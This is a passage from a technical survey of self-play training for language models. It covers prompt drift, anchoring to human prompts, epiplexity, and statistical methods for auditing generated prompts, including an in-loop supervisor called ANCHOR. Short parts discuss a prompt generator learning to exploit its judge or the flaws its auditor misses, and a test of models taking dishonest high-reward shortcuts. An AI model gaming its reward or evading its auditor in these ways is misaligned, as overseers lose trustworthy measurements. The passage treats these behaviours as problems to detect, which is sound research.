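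Ye and colleagues report results after 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts, so the last 10,000 included no originals. By the end, the buffer's contents had been replaced about four times since the originals ran out, so many prompts must have been rewrites of rewrites. Over those last 10,000 prompts, training with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised the win rate from 60.5% to 62.4% on Arena-Hard and from 57.1% to 61.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training on 60,000 human prompts gave similar results, with win rates of 62.7% on Arena-Hard and 62.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

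Ye and colleagues also varied the share of each mix-up batch that came from the buffer. A larger share from the buffer makes the originals last longer. The second column applies the same calculation to each setting, and the others give Arena-Hard win rates:

| Share from the buffer | Originals run out after | 10,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 12,000 prompts | 57.5% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
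| 50% | About 17,000 prompts | 57.3% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| 75% | About 30,000 prompts | 57.0% | 59.9% | 62.0% |

The version that kept original prompts until the end did no better than the default. All the differences are smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points, so there is no sign that eva needs original prompts in every batch, at least for a run of this length. That may not hold for other methods, because eva never trains its rewriting model, which therefore can't learn from the reward to write nonsense.

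The offline version prepares a whole set of prompts between rounds. It makes 80% of each new set by rewriting prompts from an earlier set and copies the other 20% from that same set unchanged. If the earlier set is always the previous round's, as the algorithm suggests, untouched human prompts make up 20% of the data in the first round, 4% in the second and less than 1% in the third.

Human prompts didn't guarantee stable training either. In one experiment with DPO, the responder trained on 20,000 new human prompts in each of three rounds, and its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 53.2% after the first round to 46.8% after the third. When the same first round was followed by three rounds of eva instead, the win rate rose to 61.4%.

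### How eva's prompts changed

Ye and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 to rate 10,000 prompts from each round on a five-point scale. Average complexity rose from 2.90 for the originals to 3.84 after one round and 3.98 after three, while average quality rose from 3.18 to 3.73. The share of mathematics and coding prompts also grew. The original prompts were unevenly spread over categories. The category with the lowest average reward had the widest gap between best and worst scores, so eva would choose prompts from that category for rewriting more often.

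Whether this counts as drift depends on how the responder changed, and the evidence is mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, the responder gradually improved in coding, mathematics and reasoning. But one round of eva with DPO took its accuracy on GSM8K from 24.6% to 24.3%. The same round raised its score far more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.0, which is consistent with a move from everyday requests towards harder ones.

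Editing also seems to preserve a prompt's subject better than its style. One printed example begins "Write me the code for a distributed transaction manager." The first rewrite asks the model to "craft a suite of syntax" for a transaction coordinator, which is an odd way for a programmer to ask for code. By the fourth rewrite, the task has become a flowchart and a Java program for managing cloud services. One set of eva's rewriting instructions requires prompts to sound like a real user's, but eva doesn't score prompts on whether they do.

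### Drawing questions from documents

Documents can anchor a generator without any human-written questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains one model as both generator and responder, using 20,000 documents. As the generator, the model reads a passage and writes a multiple-choice or short-answer question whose correct answer comes from the passage. As the responder, it has to answer without seeing the passage. The generator's reward is highest when four of eight answers are right and close to zero when all or none are.

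Liu and colleagues argue that a generator working from memory can ask only about things the responder also knows, because both roles share the same knowledge. A passage can contain facts the model doesn't remember, and it gives the answer a source outside the model.

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9 on 11 mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks, compared with 39.5 for R-Zero. In a separate ablation on the same model, training reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents accounted for 3.2 of the 8.1 points gained. The documents provide both the subject and the answer, and the ablation doesn't separate their effects. DARC lost less than two points when it used the document to write questions but not to label them, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the subject matter.

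The documents didn't stop the generator from adapting. When Liu and colleagues tested successive generators against one fixed responder, the responder's pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. Some of that fall may come from wrong reference answers rather than useful difficulty, because SPICE treats a question as valid if it has the right format, and no separate step checks that the passage supports the answer.

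The choice of documents had a large effect on what the responder learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| General | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Mathematical documents added 13.1 points in mathematics but only 1.9 in general reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the collections works best overall, with an average of 44.9 compared with 43.2 for mathematical documents alone. But weighting the table's two averages by number of benchmarks (seven and four) gives 44.8 for mathematical documents. Combining the collections may have changed which skills improved without raising the overall average much.

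Giving the generator a source document limits the facts in its questions more than the form of those questions. An early generator, given a passage about the Sun and Moon, produced a question about the Moon's diameter. A later one used the same passage to produce a question about an alien civilisation whose moon and star are the same size as ours. The second question has a definite answer and requires reasoning about proportions, but it reads like an exam question, and few users would ask it.

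Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, also found documents useful when a generator wrote interactive programs, such as games, for the responder to practise in. Their full method, which gives the generator documents and a memory of earlier programs, outperformed versions without some of these parts, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. The method in *WIST* searches the open web instead of using a prepared collection. It typically outperformed self-play both without documents and with a fixed collection.

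### Replacing human data or adding to it

Mixing human and generated data is also a common response to model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on earlier models' output. Rare kinds of text tend to disappear first. The outcome depends on whether each round's generated data replaces the earlier data or is added to it.

Suppose a single number describes each prompt, such as its length, and a model estimates the average from $n$ human prompts. Its error has variance $v$. The model then writes $n$ prompts centred on its estimate, and the next model learns from those. If each round's prompts replace the last, every round adds an independent error of the same size, so after $k$ rounds the variance is $kv$. If every model learns from all the prompts so far, the error from round $i$ has only $1/i$ of its usual effect, and the variance is

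$$v\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

After ten rounds, the variance is $10v$ if new prompts replace the old ones and about $1.55v$ if they accumulate. By then only a tenth of the accumulated prompts are human, but that is enough to keep the error bounded.

Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study a worst case in which an adversary controls the data. A generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new sentences that belong to it. The adversary can mix the generator's own earlier outputs, including its mistakes, into the real examples.

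Racca and colleagues prove that recycled outputs do no harm if a fixed number of examples would be enough for every language under consideration. Part of their solution is to ignore examples that match earlier outputs, which a co-evolving loop can do easily because it has a record of which prompts the generator wrote. When the number of examples needed can differ between languages, however, recycled outputs can make success impossible in some cases where the generator would otherwise succeed.

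Neither analysis includes a reward, which can push the prompts in the same direction every round. Suppose selecting prompts by reward moves the average of each round's generated prompts by $\delta$. In the calculation above, ten rounds would move the model's average by $9\delta$ with replacement and about $1.9\delta$ with accumulation. Accumulation still slows the change but no longer limits it, because the total after $k$ rounds is $\delta\left(\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1k\right)$, which grows without bound.

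Keeping a fixed share $h$ of human prompts in each round's data does set a limit. If the rest of the data comes from the latest model, the total shift settles at

$$\frac{1-h}{h}\,\delta$$

This is $\delta$ when half the prompts are human, $4\delta$ when 20% are, and $19\delta$ when 5% are.

The formula applies only if the generator learns by imitating the mixed data. R-Few's generator learns mainly from its reward, and the human prompts in the responder's training affect that reward only by changing which questions are hard for the responder. Mixing in human prompts can therefore protect the responder without limiting how far the generator drifts.

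### The costs of an anchor

A generator anchored to human data reproduces the gaps in that data. Yu and colleagues trained separate models with human examples from different subjects and tested each on a range of subjects. Examples from a subject tended to help most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped widely. They see this as a way to control what the model learns, but subjects missing from the examples will probably improve less. WebInstruct consists of questions with answers, so a generator that stays close to it may rarely write requests for advice or for a letter.

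A tight anchor also limits novelty. If R-Few rewarded closeness to human examples, the generator could maximize that term by copying one. CompassPlay's generator learned to copy for a similar reason. R-Few instead uses a loose anchor, with few examples or sometimes none, but this makes it easier for the reward to move the generator away from human prompts. Yu and colleagues compared different amounts of human data, but not different numbers of examples in the generator's prompt, so it is unclear how tight the anchor should be.

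Nor does a close resemblance to human prompts make a prompt valid. Consider this question:

> A pump empties a 240-litre tank at 8 litres a minute. How long does it take?

The answer is 30 minutes. Without "at 8 litres a minute", the question has almost the same wording and subject but no answer. R-Few could reward the shortened version just as R-Zero could, and R-Few's drift analysis would count it as difficult if a model's answer didn't match Gemini's. An anchored generator therefore still needs a validity check.

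In preference training, resemblance to human prompts may still help by keeping prompts within the range where the reward model is accurate. Ye and colleagues list the reward model's difficulty with new prompts as one possible reason eva's gains shrink over successive rounds. They didn't compare the reward model's choices with people's on both original and rewritten prompts, which would show whether editing keeps the prompts familiar enough.

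## How can drift be detected before the responder gets worse?

Training computes a reward for every prompt and answer, so average rewards are the easiest thing to monitor, but they don't detect drift reliably. The responder's average reward rises when the responder improves, but also when the prompts get easier or the answers converge on the same mistake. If the generator keeps the pass rate at its target, the average rewards of both the generator and the responder stay steady, whether the responder is learning something new or just multiplying longer and longer numbers.

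In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that rising rewards don't show that a self-play loop is still producing anything to learn from. They ran Absolute Zero's coding loop on a 3-billion-parameter model for nine iterations and compared the rewards with epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

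### Epiplexity

The measure comes from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. It starts from the shortest description of a dataset $X$, which has two parts: a model $P$ that captures the patterns, and the details that the model fails to predict. The best model makes the total as short as possible:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

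Here $|P|$ is the model's length in bits, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains only models that run within a compute budget $T$. Epiplexity is $|P^\star|$, the length of the best model. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that still looks random to a learner with that budget.

Repetitive data have little entropy or epiplexity. Random data have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no model helps to predict them. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this by training language models to predict a row of zeros and ones after a simple rule has updated it 48 times. Under one rule the loss soon reached its minimum, and under another it never fell. Under a third it kept falling as training continued, and only that rule produced high epiplexity.

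Pass rates can't make this distinction. The outcomes of the coin-flip task, for example, would add to the entropy but not to the epiplexity.

Searching every possible model is impractical, so the usual estimate comes from a single training run. Let $Z_i$ be the $i$-th piece of training data, $P_i$ the model just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ the finished model:

$$|P^\star| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\tfrac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big)$$

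Suppose a model trains on three batches of 1,000 tokens each. Just before it trains on each batch, its loss on that batch is 3.0, 2.2 and 1.6 bits per token respectively, and the finished model's loss is 1.2 on all three. The drops are 1.8, 1.0 and 0.4 bits per token. Multiplying each by 1,000 tokens and adding the results gives an estimate of 3,200 bits, which is the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

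Finzi and colleagues recommend this estimate only for rough comparisons, since it isn't a rigorous bound on the model's length. They also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the data will help with a particular task. A generator could write prompts that are rich in patterns but useless, such as a set of unanswerable questions.

### Nine iterations of rewards and epiplexity

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the generated tasks for up to 20 passes. After each pass, they added the estimated epiplexity per token to the loss per token on held-out tasks, and they reported the epiplexity from the pass with the lowest total. The rewards below are for the first and ninth iterations, and the last column gives epiplexity in thousands of bits for all nine:

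| Task | Generator's reward | Responder's reward | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a program | −0.781 to −0.332 | −0.296 to −0.150 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
| Find an input | −0.152 to −0.458 | 0.147 to 0.941 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
| Predict an output | −0.065 to 0.040 | −0.036 to 0.318 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

Five of the six rewards ended higher than they began, but the generator's reward for finding inputs fell sharply, even though Liu and colleagues describe the rewards as rising for all three tasks. Epiplexity jumped up and down without a trend. They conclude that a steadily improving reward can hide unstable or degenerate prompts.

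Under Absolute Zero's scoring, a valid task never scores below 0 and an invalid one never scores below −1, so the generator's average reward of −0.458 means that at least 45.8% of its outputs were penalized. Meanwhile, the responder's reward was close to its maximum of 1, so the valid tasks were probably too easy. Splitting the generator's reward into the share of invalid outputs and the pass rates on valid ones would have revealed a problem that the other averages didn't.

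The epiplexity figures are harder to interpret because they cluster around two levels for each task. The method of choosing a pass may cause this. More passes lower the final training loss, which raises the estimate. If two passes have nearly the same total, a tiny change in the data can switch the choice between them and make epiplexity jump. Repeating the measurement several times on the same tasks would show how much of the fluctuation comes from the estimate itself.

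The result also depends on the model that does the learning. In a separate experiment with models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the measured epiplexity of the same data first rose with model size and then fell. Anyone tracking epiplexity should therefore use the same starting model in each round.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new, lacks wide validation and can't replace task accuracy. They didn't compare the nine iterations with benchmark scores, so the experiment shows that epiplexity and reward diverge, but not that epiplexity gives early warning of a decline. In the vocabulary-dropout experiments of Dineen and colleagues, epiplexity leveled off when the loop stagnated, which is encouraging but only one case.

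### Testing the responder on human prompts

Testing the responder on held-out human prompts is more direct, because a drop in its accuracy on them is the harm that monitoring is supposed to prevent, whatever the cause.

Small falls are easier to detect when every round's responder takes the same test. Suppose accuracy is near 50% and each test has 1,000 prompts. With different prompts for each round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 2.2 points. With the same prompts, only those whose result changes matter. If a share $d$ of $n$ prompts change from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error is about

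$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

For $d=0.1$, that is 1 point, so the same 1,000 prompts can reveal a fall less than half as large.

Each kind of task should have its own score, since an average across tasks can hide a collapse on one of them, as it did for Pu and colleagues. A second set of prompts should stay unused until the end, because if the first set is used to pick the best checkpoint, its score will overstate that checkpoint's performance.

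In preference training, the test also needs a judge other than the reward model used in training, because a responder that has learned to exploit that model will also get high scores from it on human prompts.

All of this detects harm only after the responder has trained on the bad prompts. Earlier warning has to come from the prompts themselves.

### Comparing generated prompts with human ones

A classifier test measures how easily a model can tell generated prompts from human ones. The model is trained on half of a set containing equal numbers of both, then tested on the other half. If the two kinds of prompts don't differ, its accuracy will be about 50%. With 500 test prompts, chance alone would push accuracy above 54% less than one time in 20.

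If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, the share of prompts it labels "generated" is $2a-1$ higher in the generated set than in the human set. At 80% accuracy, for example, it might label 80% of generated prompts and 20% of human ones "generated", a difference of 60 percentage points.

The classifier can rely on clues that don't matter, such as language models' recognisable habits of phrasing and punctuation. Its accuracy might then reach 95% in the first round, before any drift, and have little room to rise later. Having the untrained generator paraphrase the human prompts can reduce this problem, because it gives both sets a similar style. Reading the prompts that the classifier labels with the highest confidence helps to show which clues it uses.

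An embedding-distance test can keep registering change after a classifier has reached its ceiling. It turns every prompt into an embedding and compares average similarities. Let $k$ be a similarity that equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Write $\bar{k}_{hh}$ for its average between pairs of human prompts, $\bar{k}_{gg}$ for pairs of generated prompts, and $\bar{k}_{hg}$ for pairs with one of each. The distance is

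$$D = \bar{k}_{hh} + \bar{k}_{gg} - 2\bar{k}_{hg}$$

Statisticians call $D$ the squared maximum mean discrepancy. We can check whether a value of $D$ could be due to chance by shuffling the labels "human" and "generated" many times and recalculating $D$ each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the sets probably differ.

The three averages are more useful than their total, because different kinds of drift can produce the same distance:

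| Situation | $\bar{k}_{hh}$ | $\bar{k}_{gg}$ | $\bar{k}_{hg}$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to human prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Narrowed to fewer types | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Moved to new subjects | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With plain cosine similarity, $D$ compares only the average embeddings of the two sets, so it can fail to detect when a generator's prompts have narrowed to a few types on either side of the human average.

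Neither test detects unanswerable prompts, such as the tank question without its pumping rate. Both tests can also flag useful change. A generator that writes intermediate problems leading towards an unsolved theorem, or harder problems than people usually set, should move away from the human set. A large distance is therefore a reason to read a sample of prompts, but it only sometimes justifies stopping training.

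### How many prompts should an audit include?

Validity has to be measured separately, by testing whether prompts have answers. *V-Zero* (2026) trains a model on its own questions about images and counts a question as valid if it is correctly formatted. The valid share rose from 64.9% to 99.1% after one iteration, but a correctly formatted question can still be unanswerable.

Li and colleagues audited 200 questions per round when they found that R-Zero's valid share had fallen from 76.5% to 39.5%. For a measured share $p$ and $n$ randomly chosen prompts, the 95% interval extends about

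$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

on either side. At 39.5% with 200 prompts, that is 6.8 points, so the true share of prompts the auditor would accept probably lies between about 33% and 46%. The fall of 37 points is far too large to be sampling error. But R-Zero's apparent recovery to 49.0% in round ten is only 1.9 standard errors above the round-five figure, so it could be chance.

An alarm has to catch smaller falls. To detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, meaning that the test will notice a real change four times in five, each round needs about

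$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts, if the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Detecting a fall from 76.5% to 70% takes about 720 prompts per round. With 200, the test would miss it about two times in three. A test that looks only for falls, and ignores rises, reduces the requirement to about 570.

Comparing rounds that are further apart also makes drift easier to detect. If validity falls by 6.5 points in each of two rounds, the combined fall of 13 points is detectable with about 190 prompts per round. The smaller audit can therefore detect the same drift, but a round later.

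### When the auditor is wrong

These calculations treat the auditor's verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that it accepts a share $a$ of valid prompts and a share $b$ of invalid ones. If the true valid share is $v$, the measured share will be

$$m = av + b(1-v), \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, a measured 76.5% corresponds to a true share of about 81%, and a measured 39.5% to about 28%. Stable errors therefore make the fall look smaller than it is, so audits need more prompts to detect it. With these error rates, a true fall from 76.5% to 70% would appear as a fall of only 4.6 points, and detecting it would take about 1,550 prompts per round.

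Errors that change during training are more dangerous. If the true valid share falls from 80% to 60% while the generator's flaws become subtler and $b$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the measured share falls only from 76% to 74%.

Human labels on a random sample of each round's audited prompts can reveal this, though a small sample gives only a rough correction. If people find 50 invalid prompts and the auditor accepts 10 of them, the estimate of $b$ is 20% with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The labels have to come from every round, because error rates measured in the first may not hold in later ones.

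The generator's reward should also exclude the auditor's verdicts. Otherwise the generator can learn which flaws the auditor misses, and the measured share will rise as it learns.

### ANCHOR: a supervisor inside the loop

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside language model to influence training as well as to observe it. It adds a 30-billion-parameter supervisor to the loops of Absolute Zero and R-Zero. The supervisor can review five phases of each step: the generated task, the plan, the reasoning, the output, and statistics on how many answers passed checking. A setting controls how often it reviews each phase, and in the main experiments it did so at every step.

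The supervisor describes problems and can ask the model to redo a phase, but it doesn't supply answers or corrections. After each batch, a language model summarises its comments and merges them into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the generator and responder receive in later steps. The original rewards stay in place.

The table shows how supervision changed the results, in percentage points, compared with the same loop without it. "Attacks" combines three measures of how often harmful requests succeed, so lower is better. "Resistance" is the share of test cases in which the model avoids a dishonest or harmful shortcut that earned high ratings in its past records:

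| Loop and model | Coding | Mathematics | Attacks | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 3B coding model | +0.8 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B general model | −0.7 | +1.9 | −0.6 | +9.7 |
| Absolute Zero, 7B coding model | +1.5 | −1.6 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| Absolute Zero, 14B coding model | +0.3 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +4.8 |
| R-Zero, 4B model | +1.3 | −1.8 | −6.0 | +24.4 |
| R-Zero, 8B model | −0.9 | +0.2 | −4.9 | +39.1 |

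Coding improved in four of the six models and mathematics in three, so supervision had no consistent effect on ability. But attacks succeeded less often in every model. They also succeeded less often than in a control with fixed safety instructions and no supervisor, so the changing feedback seems to have helped.

The resistance scores come from only 41 cases. The 7-billion-parameter coding model's gain of 7.3 points amounts to three cases, and the largest gain amounts to 16 cases. The test covers choices such as giving a customer an unjustified refund, so it doesn't show whether a generator learned to exploit its judge.

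The experiments also don't show that the supervisor prevents prompt drift. Its checklist for generated tasks has one item, detecting prompt injection or malicious intent. It doesn't cover unanswerable, trivial or repetitive tasks. The reported scores all measure the trained model's behaviour, not the quality of the prompts. A different checklist could cover these failures, but the supervisor's ability to detect them would need to be tested.

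Shi and colleagues checked the quality of the feedback. A stronger model judged 87% to 96% of sampled comments correct, depending on the run, and an outside doctoral student also rated them highly. But the samples came from the middle of training, and the ratings give little information about problems the supervisor failed to mention.

Removing feedback about the checking results lowered scores the most, by an average of 14.3%, compared with 5.2% for feedback about tasks. Reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave nearly all the benefit of reviewing everything. If that also holds for prompt audits, a modest random sample of each round may be enough to guide corrections.

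### A monitoring routine

The routine below is a synthesis of the evidence, and none of the experiments behind it tested it as a whole. Each measurement covers a failure that others can miss:

| Measurement | Failure it catches | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of a frozen copy of the responder on each round's prompts | Trivial prompts | The frozen copy passes more of them |
| Validity audit before and after the data gate, with human checks | Unanswerable prompts, and a gate that favours them | The valid share falls, or is lower after the gate |
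| Share of prompts in the largest types, judged by structure instead of wording and compared across rounds | Repetition, including tunnel vision and recycled questions | A few types take up more of the pool, or old ones return |
| Classifier and embedding tests against human prompts | Off-distribution prompts | The sets become easier to separate or further apart |
| Comparison of the judge's choices with those of people or a checker | Judge-exploiting prompts | Agreement falls on the prompts with the highest rewards |
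| Epiplexity, with the same starting model each time | Random outcomes, or little left to learn | A sustained fall across several rounds |
| Responder's accuracy on held-out human prompts, by task | Harm from any cause | Accuracy falls on the same prompts |

In a loop like R-Zero's, the best time to check the prompts is after the generator freezes and before the responder trains. A failed check can then stop the round before the prompts harm the responder. Methods that update both roles at once, such as Language Self-Play, have no such pause, so they need regular checkpoints that let training return to a point before the warning signs appeared.

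Seven measurements will also produce false alarms. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per round, at least one will go off in about 30% of rounds. Lowering each chance to 1% reduces that to about 7%, but makes small changes harder to detect. A reasonable compromise is to keep the sensitive thresholds, audit more of the same round's prompts after a single warning, and stop the round if the larger sample confirms the problem.
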